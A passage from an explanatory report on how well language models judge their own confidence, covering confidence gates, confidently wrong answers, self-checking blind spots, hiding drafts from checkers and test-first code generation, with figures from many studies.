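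- after the answer: cᵢ, the result of this attempt

The model receives a reward of 1 − (confidence − target)² for each estimate, plus rewards for a correct answer and the right format. If 24 of 32 attempts succeed, the pre-answer target is 0.75 on every attempt. The post-answer target is 1 on the 24 successes and 0 on the eight failures.

In one of the paper's examples, attempting the problem gave the model a warning that the question alone couldn't have given. The problem says that one person caught the flu and that 196 people had it after two rounds of infection, and asks how many people each person infected per round. The 7-billion-parameter model started with a confidence of 0.80. It set up the equation 1 + x + x² = 196, found no whole-number solution, guessed 14 and lowered its confidence to 0.30. (The correct equation is (1 + x)² = 196, which gives 13.) If the wrong equation had happened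 to have a whole-number solution, the model wouldn't have had this warning.

The researchers compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods on mathematics problems. For CALIBER, the table gives the AUROC of the post-answer figure.

| Method | When the model states confidence | Training target | AUROC, 7B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA-lite | before | share of attempts right | 0.681 | 0.508 |
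| COREA-lite | after | share of attempts right | 0.793 | 0.787 |
| RLCR | after | this attempt | 0.753 | 0.807 |
| DCPO-lite | after | average of the two | 0.780 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | both | matched to each position | 0.806 | 0.797 |

CoCA-lite and COREA-lite are the closest comparison, because both train the model to predict its general success rate and differ in whether it states its confidence before or after answering. Stating it afterward raised AUROC by 0.11 for the smaller model and 0.28 for the larger one. COREA-lite also shows that reasoning helps a model judge the question as well as its attempt. Although it was trained on the general success rate, for the smaller model it separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR, which was trained on individual results.

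Part of the gap may come from the training method rather than the timing. The algorithm compares the total rewards of different attempts at the same question. The pre-answer target is the same for all of them, so if the model outputs 0.8 each time, every attempt earns the same pre-answer reward and the comparison provides no training signal for that figure. The other rewards vary more and largely determine the comparison. When the researchers trained everything together from the start, pre-answer confidence collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered.

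CALIBER therefore begins with a period of training on pre-answer confidence alone. The paper describes no such period for CoCA-lite, which also omits the original CoCA's technique of applying each reward only to the tokens responsible for it. So the AUROC of 0.508 doesn't show that a 30-billion-parameter model can't judge its chances before it answers.

CALIBER's estimates from before and after answering allow a comparison that includes the extra training. On the mathematics problems, the smaller model's confidence before answering averaged 0.785 for answers that turned out correct and 0.626 for those that didn't. After answering, the averages were 0.835 and 0.545, so the gap grew from 0.16 to 0.29. The larger model's gap grew from 0.02 (0.936 and 0.912) to 0.22 (0.868 and 0.646). On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the larger model's confidence before answering averaged 0.88,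 but it got only about 5% right. Even with the extra training, its estimates before answering were nearly useless for telling which answers would be wrong.

To test whether the targets mattered, the researchers swapped them. In theory, the swap should harm post-answer confidence more. If a model's true success rate on a question is q, the expected squared error of a pre-answer estimate p against individual results is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest at p = q, so individual results are a noisy target for pre-answer confidence but correct on average. But training post-answer confidence on the shared success rate rewards the model for ignoring signs that a particular attempt went wrong.

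On the familiar mathematics problems, swapping the targets had mixed results for the 7-billion-parameter model, slightly improving ECE from 0.028 to 0.024 but lowering AUROC from 0.806 to 0.790. It made the larger model worse on both measures, with ECE rising from 0.022 to 0.087 and AUROC falling from 0.797 to 0.739. On three sets of questions unlike the training data, the matched targets gave lower ECE for both models. The paper describes 400 initial steps for the swapped version but 100 for the larger CALIBER model, so some of that model's advantage over the swapped version may come from the schedule.

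### Reasoning matters more than having an answer

Seeing its answer may do little to help a model judge its chances unless it reasoned first. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested DeepSeek-R1-32B on 270 questions and always asked for confidence after the answer. When the model answered without reasoning, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.56. Forcing it to reason for 100 to 500 tokens before answering raised the AUROC to 0.80. On factual questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after reasoning, even though the answers got no more accurate.

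Podolak and Verma think the improvement comes from exploring alternatives. Sampling ten short answers without reasoning and scoring how much they disagreed gave an AUROC of 0.88. A 200-token chain of reasoning, which used about the same number of tokens, gave 0.72. In another test, GPT-4o-mini read only DeepSeek's reasoning and predicted DeepSeek's answer. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty predicted errors almost as well (AUROC 0.841) as DeepSeek's own confidence did (0.851).

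They conclude that the model has no stored uncertainty and has to generate it by reasoning. That seems too general, since Kale found useful information in other models' networks before those models had answered. But confidence from a model that barely reasons may give a gate little useful information.

Programming may be a counterexample. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks that required changes to real software projects. One agent estimated the chance of success after exploring the code but before any attempt, and another estimated it after seeing a proposed fix. Both used the same model as the agent that wrote the fix, and neither could run the code.

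| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The earlier estimate was better for all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible fix, the reviewing agent gave 82%, but the fix failed. The reviewer saw only the finished code, not the work that led to it, whereas CALIBER's post-answer estimate also draws on the reasoning.

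Post-answer estimates also differ from one another. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, P(True) had a lower AUROC than confidence stated with the answer for DeepSeek Flash (0.920 against 0.956) but a higher one for Claude Sonnet 5 (0.959 against 0.937). These differences may be due to chance, because each model made so few errors. DeepSeek's P(True) also averaged only 0.776, although the model got 90.9% of the questions right, so a threshold chosen for one measure wouldn't suit the other.

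### Other languages and local knowledge

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Marathi, a language of western India. Translating the English questions into Marathi changed ECE by at most 0.051, whether measured before or after the answer. Both models were much worse calibrated on 201 new questions that native speakers wrote from regional news. GPT-5.4's pre-answer ECE was 0.421, compared with 0.195 on English trivia, and Claude's was 0.378, compared with 0.071.

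On the local questions, the models still judged their chances better after answering, but not well enough to make confidence a good basis for a gate. AUROC rose from 0.521 to 0.579 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.558 to 0.616 for Claude. Kale notes that the local questions also differed from the translated ones in other ways, so local knowledge may not explain the whole drop. Still, a designer who tests confidence only on translated questions could badly overestimate how well it will work for local users.

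### Better on average, but not at the top

The confidence estimate with the higher AUROC isn't always the better one for a gate, because it can still assign very high confidence to a few wrong answers. Suppose again that ten of 100 answers are wrong. If the ten errors are spread evenly among the 50 answers with the lowest pre-answer confidence, pre-answer confidence has an AUROC of about 0.78. If eight of the errors have the lowest post-answer confidence and the other two have the highest, post-answer confidence has an AUROC of 0.80.

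If the budget covers ten checks, checking the answers with the lowest post-answer confidence reaches eight of the ten errors, while using pre-answer confidence reaches about two. If it covers 50, using pre-answer confidence reaches all ten, while using post-answer confidence still misses the two errors with the highest confidence. Post-answer confidence, which has the higher AUROC, is therefore much better for the small budget but worse for the large one.

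A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated at the extremes. When Kadavath and colleagues asked their largest model whether given answers were true or false, its probabilities were well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

Models also remain highly confident in some kinds of wrong answers after giving them. In Kale, two people sorted 200 wrong answers by cause. Answers based on made-up facts had the highest average confidence, 0.837 before answering and 0.758 after. If a system checked only answers with confidence below 0.7, an answer with this group's average confidence would go unchecked under either estimate.

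## How often are models confidently wrong?

Researchers measure this in several ways, and the results can differ widely. In case 2 of the earlier example, the model got 140 of its 700 confident answers wrong, and 100 of the 300 it doubted. Its confident errors were therefore 14% of all answers, 20% of confident answers and 58% of all errors. The 20% figure is the useful one for someone deciding whether to trust a confident answer. The 58% figure matters most for a confidence gate, because it is the share of errors the gate would never check.

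Published figures on confident errors can't always be converted from one measure to another. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that Meta AI answered a legal question wrongly with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 31.7% of all cases, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for GPT-5.2. Although GPT-5.2 had the lowest figure, most of its errors could still have been this confident if it made few errors overall.

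### Where confident errors come from

Models are sometimes confidently wrong because they learned something false. A model that learned the wrong date for a battle will probably give that date every time, and nothing in its reasoning will conflict with it. Looking up the date would expose the error, but asking the model again wouldn't.

Other errors are slips, in which the model can produce the right answer but doesn't on this attempt. The missing factor of 5 in the factorial problem is a slip if the model usually counts it. Solving the problem again often exposes a slip.

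A model can also misread the question. For example, it might count every zero in 125 factorial when asked only for the zeros at the end. The count may be accurate, and a program the model writes to check it will give the same wrong answer if it also counts every zero.

Unfamiliar inputs make all of these more common, often without lowering confidence. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, accuracy fell on modern statutory cases, but average confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10. Kale's questions from Marathi news, described in the previous section, had a similar effect on calibration. A confidence threshold chosen on familiar questions may let through far more errors on unfamiliar ones.

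Wrong answers given with 0.95 confidence look the same from the outside, whatever caused them. Slips, where the model misses a question it can answer correctly, are the easiest to isolate because a researcher can test the same question under other conditions.

### Wrong despite knowing the answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for slips that a confidence threshold would miss. They took factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and used open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. The procedure had three steps:

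1. The model answered each question six times, once with its most likely tokens and five times with some randomness. If all six answers matched the reference, the researchers counted the answer as known.
2. They asked the known questions again after a short introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept those the model now got wrong.
3. They measured how certain the model was of each wrong answer.

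The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and *semantic entropy*, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the slips were on the certain side of the threshold.

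For the basic Mistral model, an answer counted as "certain" if its first-token probability was above only 0.5, and about 20% of the slips were above that threshold. In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about 20% were above 0.9, so a gate that checked only answers below 0.9 would have missed them too.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended the work with 56 more natural prompts. Even a line asking for truthful and accurate responses could cause a slip. Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the plain prompt, but switched to the Arctic fox when that line was added. With the natural prompts, the models slipped on 4% to 11% of the questions they knew, and 9% to 43% of those slips came with high certainty. Multiplying the highest figures gives confident slips on fewer than 5% of known questions.

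To test whether the models knew these answers, the researchers used *steering*, which adds a vector to the network's internal state to push it from wrong answers toward right ones. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of slips, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never got right. The difference supports the distinction between slips and ignorance, although steering didn't correct most slips.

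They then compared ways of preventing or filtering out errors. Prompting the model to reflect worked worst on confident slips. Filters based on certainty did next worst, despite good overall accuracy. The researchers had selected these errors for their certainty, but with different measures from the ones the filters used, so the result suggests that replacing one confidence score with another may not help much. Probes did better, and one trained on extra examples of confident slips did best, by 1% to 5%.

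These percentages don't apply directly to current chatbots, because the models were small and the researchers chose prompts to elicit errors. Six right answers in one format are also an imperfect test of knowledge. But the experiments do show that a model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly.

### Why agreement misses shared errors

If a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question with probability q on each attempt, the chance that n more attempts all repeat it is qⁿ. For a rare slip with q = 0.1, three more attempts will all repeat the error only once in a thousand times, so disagreement will almost always expose it. For a false belief with q = 0.95, three more attempts will all repeat it 86% of the time, and ten will all repeat it 60% of the time. More attempts give a better estimate of q, but a high q shows only that the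 model is consistent.

This happened with several of DeepSeek's errors in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) point out the same weakness in their proposed rule, which stops a model's reasoning when its stated confidence is much higher than the agreement among its samples. If all the samples share an error, the two figures match and the rule doesn't detect it.

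Slips caused by something in the prompt can also behave like false beliefs, because every new sample starts from the same prompt. Of the certainty-based filters in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the one that measured the diversity of sampled answers missed the most errors.

Changing the prompt helps only partly. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident slips under the child's introduction with those under a story about two students preparing for a test. For the instruction-trained Mistral on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by first-token probability, 36% of the questions that led to a confident slip under either prompt did so under both. Random sets of slips of the same size overlapped by 8%.

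A different model may give a better second opinion when slips are the main concern. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found that two models' slips overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, among questions both models knew. Comparing answers across models is less helpful for false beliefs, which models could share if they learned from the same mistaken text.

### Newer and larger models

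Large models still make confident errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had flagship models from six companies act as financial analysts and answer 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of invented documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. It got 82.9% right, and a rule of checking only answers with confidence below 90 would have checked none of its 21 errors.

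Sánchez later judged two of the questions defective and found that some of the paper's conclusions depended on the automatic grader, so a few of those 21 errors may not be real. A higher threshold might also have separated some of them from the correct answers. But a threshold that works for one model can be useless for another. On an easier chart-reading test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average confidence of 97.8 and got 84.3% right, while Claude Fable 5 had an average confidence of 89.3 and got 97.1% right.

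*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, of 9,852 items. The models judged whether a text contained a particular kind of error, such as a false fact or a failure to follow an instruction, and gave a probability for the verdict. GPT-6 Sol's confidence was at least 0.9 on 88% of all its verdicts and on 69% of its wrong ones. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 65% and 47%. Four specialised models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text, were that confident on only 10% to 30% of their wrong verdicts.

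In programming, averages alone show that models are overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to review finished code and predict whether it would succeed. Average confidence was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, compared with an actual success rate of 35%. It was 77% compared with 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% compared with 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Even if Gemini had given every successful fix a confidence of 100%, its average confidence in the failures would have been about 71%.

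More encouragingly, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of multiple-choice question in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), and its probabilities clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. Underconfidence makes a gate check more right answers, which wastes effort but lets fewer errors through. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated, with confidence mostly near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Calibration generally improved with more reasoning and larger models, though newer models weren't always better.

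*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found an advantage for models that reason before answering. The correlation between their stated confidence and their actual chance of being right averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for other models. Their confidence values were also finer-grained, with about 61% being multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the others. Coarse values limit what a gate can do, because it can't separate two answers that both have a confidence of 95%.

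### Errors on both sides of a working gate

*AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026) reports error rates above and below the threshold of a confidence gate in a real system. The system, a competition entry, classifies politicians' interview answers as clear replies, ambivalent replies or clear refusals to answer. A model first assigns a label and states its confidence. If the confidence is 0.95 or higher, the label is final. Otherwise, the system makes one or two more model calls to reconsider it.

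Kawada analysed the system on 308 development examples with the model GLM-4.7. The gate sent 162 of them straight to output. The error counts below follow from the published rates.

| Stated confidence | Examples | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 16 | 37.5% | 6 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 2 | 50.0% | 1 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 34 | 23.5% | 8 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 94 | 21.3% | 20 |
| 0.95 and above | 162 | 19.1% | 31 |

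By this count, 31 of 66 errors (47%) lay above the gate and went unexamined. The paper's overall accuracy figures imply 69 errors after the first classification and 76 after the extra calls, which would lower the share to 45% or 41%.

Confidence predicted errors poorly on this task. The error rate was 19.1% above the threshold and 24.0% below it, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few examples. Treating each band in the table as one confidence level gives an AUROC of about 0.55, barely above guessing. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 would have avoided many checks but left 51 of the 66 errors unchecked. Some of the errors may be matters of opinion, because human annotators often disagree about whether a politician has answered the question.

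The checks lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 75.3%, introducing about seven more errors than they removed, but raised macro-F1 from 55.9% to 73.0%. The competition scored systems by macro-F1, which gives the three classes equal weight even though two-thirds of the examples were ambivalent. The system made 457 model calls, while running every step on every example would have taken 924.

### Can longer reasoning make wrong answers more confident?

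Longer reasoning often reduces a model's errors, but it could also raise the model's confidence in the errors that remain. Hiremath and Hiremath call one form of this *calibration drift*, in which expected calibration error (ECE) first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer. In their explanation, the first steps commit the model to a hypothesis and each later step builds on the earlier ones, so the chain becomes more coherent whether or not the hypothesis is right. If confidence depends on coherence, it will keep rising after accuracy has stopped improving.

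Their experiment doesn't support this well. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions with four instructions, ranging from "answer directly" to working through several approaches. The longest reasoning had the best calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015. It also had the smallest gap between average confidence and accuracy, at 0.245, compared with 0.493 with no reasoning. The 0.015 and 0.245 can't both be right, since ECE can never be smaller than that gap on the same answers. They could use only 574 of the 1,368 responses they collected.

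Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have stronger evidence in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on five sets of questions with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On average, more reasoning improved accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points from low to high reasoning and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, ECE got worse and accuracy rose only a little, since reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

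The researchers then looked only at questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning level. From low to high reasoning, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. ECE equals average confidence when every answer is wrong, so both models became more confident in their errors.

What this does to a gate depends on the right answers too. If longer reasoning raised every confidence value by 7 points, raising the threshold by 7 points would leave the gate checking the same answers. The danger is in keeping the old threshold, or in confidence values so close to 100% that right and wrong answers can no longer be told apart. (Systems that stop reasoning once confidence is high enough, and can stop on a wrong answer, have a later section.)

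### Doubted answers are still more likely to be wrong

Confidence can still be useful. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on seven tasks. They measured confidence using the probabilities of the permitted labels or, for open questions, a version of P(True). Each model's average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81. In a test on trivia questions, looking up sources only when confidence was low achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the searches. Searching for a random 58% of the questions should achieve about 58% of the gain.

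A model can be very overconfident and still rank problems usefully by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of solving 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. It solved 2 of the 42 problems it rated between 50% and 59%, and 3 of the 8 it rated between 80% and 89%. The AUROC was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. These estimates are about problems rather than finished answers, so they would be more useful for deciding which problems to attempt than which proofs to check.

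Liu and colleagues also tried passing the least confident verdicts of the best specialised model to two weaker ones. This beat the best single model by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points on three of the five kinds of error. They used the same items to choose how many verdicts to pass on and to measure the gains, so the gains are somewhat optimistic.

In the published figures for GPT-6 Sol, the doubted 12% of verdicts contained 31% of the errors, and the confident 88% contained the other 69%. Doubted verdicts were therefore wrong about 3.3 times as often as confident ones, calculated as (31 / 12) / (69 / 88).

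| Model and task | Threshold | Answers above it | Errors above it | Error rate of doubted answers, relative to confident ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, judging texts | 0.90 | 88% | 69% | 3.3 times |
| GPT-6 Luna, judging texts | 0.90 | 65% | 47% | 2.1 times |
| GLM-4.7, political answers | 0.95 | 53% | 47% | 1.3 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, financial documents | 0.90 | 100% | 100% | no doubted answers |

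GPT-6 Luna and GLM-4.7 make the same share of their errors above the gate, but doubt is a much better sign of error for Luna. GPT-6 Sol makes most of its errors above the gate, a larger share than either, because most of its verdicts are above it. Even so, each of Sol's doubted verdicts is a better target for a check than a doubted verdict from the other two.

If checks on doubted and confident verdicts use the same resources, the error rates also determine how well checks must work on doubted verdicts for checking them to find more errors than checking confident ones. For GPT-6 Sol, the catch rate on doubted verdicts must be at least about 30% of the catch rate on confident ones. The figure is 48% for Luna and 80% for GLM-4.7, so a gate for GLM-4.7 would lose its advantage if checks were even moderately worse at finding errors in doubted verdicts.

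The error rates alone don't show whether that happens. Kawada's extra calls never ran on the 162 confident labels, so we don't know how many of the 31 errors they would have corrected, or how many of the 131 correct labels they would have made wrong.

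## Does seeing its own answer make a model a worse checker?

Removing a confidence gate would get a model's confident errors checked, but that helps only if the checker can find them. The cheapest checker is the model that made them. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, made a model check every answer it gave, in three steps:

1. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions without reasoning. It stated its confidence by picking one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
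2. It saw each question again with its answer, labelled as its own, and judged whether the answer was correct by writing Y or N.
3. It saw the question, the answer and its verdict, and wrote what it now believed to be the right answer.

Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, a catch rate of 32%. It had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, so about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. A rejection was therefore a good sign of an error, but an endorsement lowered the chance that an answer was wrong only from 24.5% to about 18%.

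The second attempt raised accuracy to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Some of the errors it found but couldn't fix might have been easy to correct with a search engine or a person's help.

### Where the verdict comes from

Gemma's stated confidence predicted which of its wrong answers it would reject and which it would endorse, with an AUROC of a little over 0.7. The probabilities of the answer's tokens predicted this no better than chance.

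Kumaran and colleagues explain this with a distinction from neuroscience. In a *first-order* account, the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. A model that always picks its most likely answer then has no basis for calling that answer wrong, because no other answer had more support. In a *second-order* account, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer. The researchers compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may think of Sydney, then recognise that it's wrong.

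They looked for this second signal at the line break just after the answer. A language model processes text in order, so its internal state at that point can reflect the question and the answer but not the later instruction to check. A probe on that state predicted, with an AUROC of 0.958, which wrong answers Gemma would reject. It also weakly predicted which changed answers would be right (0.614), while stated confidence was close to chance.

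To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers scrambled the answer inside the checking prompt, which left Gemma almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the normal internal state only at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Erasing that state with the rest intact did no harm, apparently because the answer's last token carries much of the same information.

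The probe's score also correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma later favoured Y over N, so the model had largely formed its verdict before anyone asked for one. This kind of check is close to measuring the model's confidence a second time. A model that reasons at length while checking might do better.

### What removing the gate gains

If a model tends to endorse the errors it was confident about, making it check everything may achieve little. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and is confident in half of them. When it rereads its answers, it catches 50% of the doubted errors and 14% of the confident ones. These rates are invented, but they match Gemma's overall catch rate of 32% and give an AUROC of 0.71, close to the published figure. An independent check that caught 80% of both kinds would catch 80 of the 100 errors, compared with 32 for rereading.

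| Checker | Errors found with the gate | Errors found without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, rereading | 25 | 32 |
| Independent check | 40 | 80 |

Removing the gate finds seven more errors with the weak checker and 40 more with the independent one. Replacing the weak checker while keeping the gate finds 15 more, so a designer who could make only one change would do better to replace the checker. A one-letter verdict takes very little compute, though, so finding the extra seven errors could still be worthwhile.

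### The same error in someone else's message

A model might endorse its errors because it made them, or because it doesn't know better. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these explanations by planting identical errors in two places. In one version, the model's own reply already contained the error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model continued writing from there. In the other, the same words were in the user's message and the model began a new reply. Tsui defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

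1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A value of 0% means the error's location made no difference, and 100% means the model never recovered from errors in its own reply. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that weren't trained to reason at length. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

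| Problems | Error in the model's reply | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, while models trained to reason at length had little or none. Tsui attributes the difference to training text, because ordinary examples of good answers rarely show someone making a mistake and correcting it.

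The experiment measures something different from Gemma's Y or N, because nobody asks the model to check the error in its own reply. The reply may already look finished, so the model can stop there, and "Wait" makes stopping less natural. The two versions also differ in whether the model starts a new turn, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of this from the effect of who made the error. The 64.5% therefore measures how often models fail to correct themselves unprompted, and they may do better when asked.

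Tsui also found a direction in the network's internal state that distinguishes the two versions. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from only 1.9% of the errors planted in its replies to school mathematics problems. Pushing its state toward the user-message version raised this to as much as 31.4%, still well below the 65.2% recovery rate when the error was in the user's message. "Wait" hardly moved the state in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

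Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They model an error as a small disturbance in the network's state and use a number ρ, the spectral radius, to describe whether such disturbances grow or die away as the model writes. In their theory, the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. A word such as "Wait" overcomes it when the word's relative effect on the state is greater than

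(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The theory doesn't explain the effect, partly because these two claims conflict. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word would work, and Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous there. To explain why "Wait" works, they use ρ = 0.95, but at that value their theory predicts no blind spot. The proof also treats a user's error as fixed text and a model's error as a disturbance in its state, but Tsui planted both as fixed text.

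### Natural errors are harder to catch

Planted errors may be less plausible than the ones models make themselves. To test the effect of plausibility, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each of 1,929 of the trivia questions. They presented these to Gemma as "the candidate's answer".

| Wrong answer | Share Gemma endorsed |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| Plausible alternative | 31% |
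| Related but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Unrelated | 2% |

Plausibility matters, but the gap between 59% and 31% doesn't show that Gemma favours its own work. Gemma's own wrong answers all come from questions it got wrong, while the planted ones come from the whole set. Gemma knew the right answer to most questions in that set, which makes a wrong answer easier to reject.

Tsui's results with natural errors suggest the same conclusion. Tsui showed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters their own errors as part of a user's message. They corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the questions. Some of the problems were at olympiad level, but leaving out the two hardest sources raised the highest correction rate only to 12.5%. Models this small seem to make most natural errors because they lack knowledge or skill, which attributing the answer to a user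 can't provide.

### Hiding the first answer

Another way to test the effect of seeing an answer is to hide it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then let the model change its answer, either showing it its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". The prompt also contained advice from a fictitious second model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out too.

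Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Its confidence in the first answer was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden but about 21 percentage points too high when it was visible, even though seeing the answer gave Gemma no new information about the city.

The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. The researchers also ruled out the possibility that Gemma was simply copying the visible answer, using an easy task in which it chose which of two numbers was even. When they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its own answer in place.

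More changes don't necessarily mean better checking, however. When the advice disagreed, Gemma changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. With its answer hidden, its confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as the stated reliability of the advice justified. Seeing the answer made Gemma too stubborn, while hiding it left Gemma too easily swayed. A system that hides the first answer from a checker should probably also avoid telling it that someone disagrees. (People show related biases, which a later section covers.)

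### Checking facts without rereading the draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, measured whether hiding the answer improves the final result. Their method has a model write a draft, plan questions to test the draft's claims, answer those questions, and revise the draft. For example, one model listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The planned question was "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and the model correctly answered Chicago.

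In the *joint* version, the model answers the questions with the draft in view. In the *factored* version, it answers each question in a separate call without the draft. The researchers compared the two using Llama 65B, an older open model.

| Task and measure | Draft only | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace, share of listed names correct | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
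| Members of Wikipedia categories, share correct | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Questions with several answers, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Biographies, factual accuracy score out of 100 | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the model gave. The factored version did better on all four tasks, but on three of them most of the improvement came from checking at all. The first two tasks had only 56 and 55 questions, so small differences between versions there could be due to chance.

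How the model phrased the questions also mattered. A yes-or-no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" reveals the draft's claim even when the draft is hidden. On the Wikipedia categories, the factored version got 22% of its answers right with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained.

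The largest gain on biographies came from a separate step in which the model saw the draft again. After answering the questions without the draft, the model compared each answer with it and marked any inconsistencies, which raised the score from 63.7 to 71.4. Hiding the draft helps while the model gathers evidence, but finding conflicts requires comparing that evidence with the draft.

### Tests written before the code

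Programmers often write tests before the code, so that the tests describe what the program should do rather than what it happens to do. Language models can do the same. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to take the expected results from the problem description, "never from what the code currently returns".

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compared tests that models wrote before the code with tests they wrote after it. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten programs for each task in three sets of Python problems. The researchers kept only programs that gave wrong results but passed at least half of the reference tests, then chose the hardest fault for each task. Tests written after the faulty code found about 14% of the faults, while tests written before it found 25%.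 Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the difference.

This is better evidence about real checking than planted errors are, because models made these faults themselves. But even the tests written first missed three faults in four. Writing tests first doesn't help if the model has misread the task. *TDD-Agent* (2026) is a system that writes tests first and then improves both tests and code. It beat the methods it was compared with, but its tests also missed hidden defects, which accounted for many of its remaining failures.

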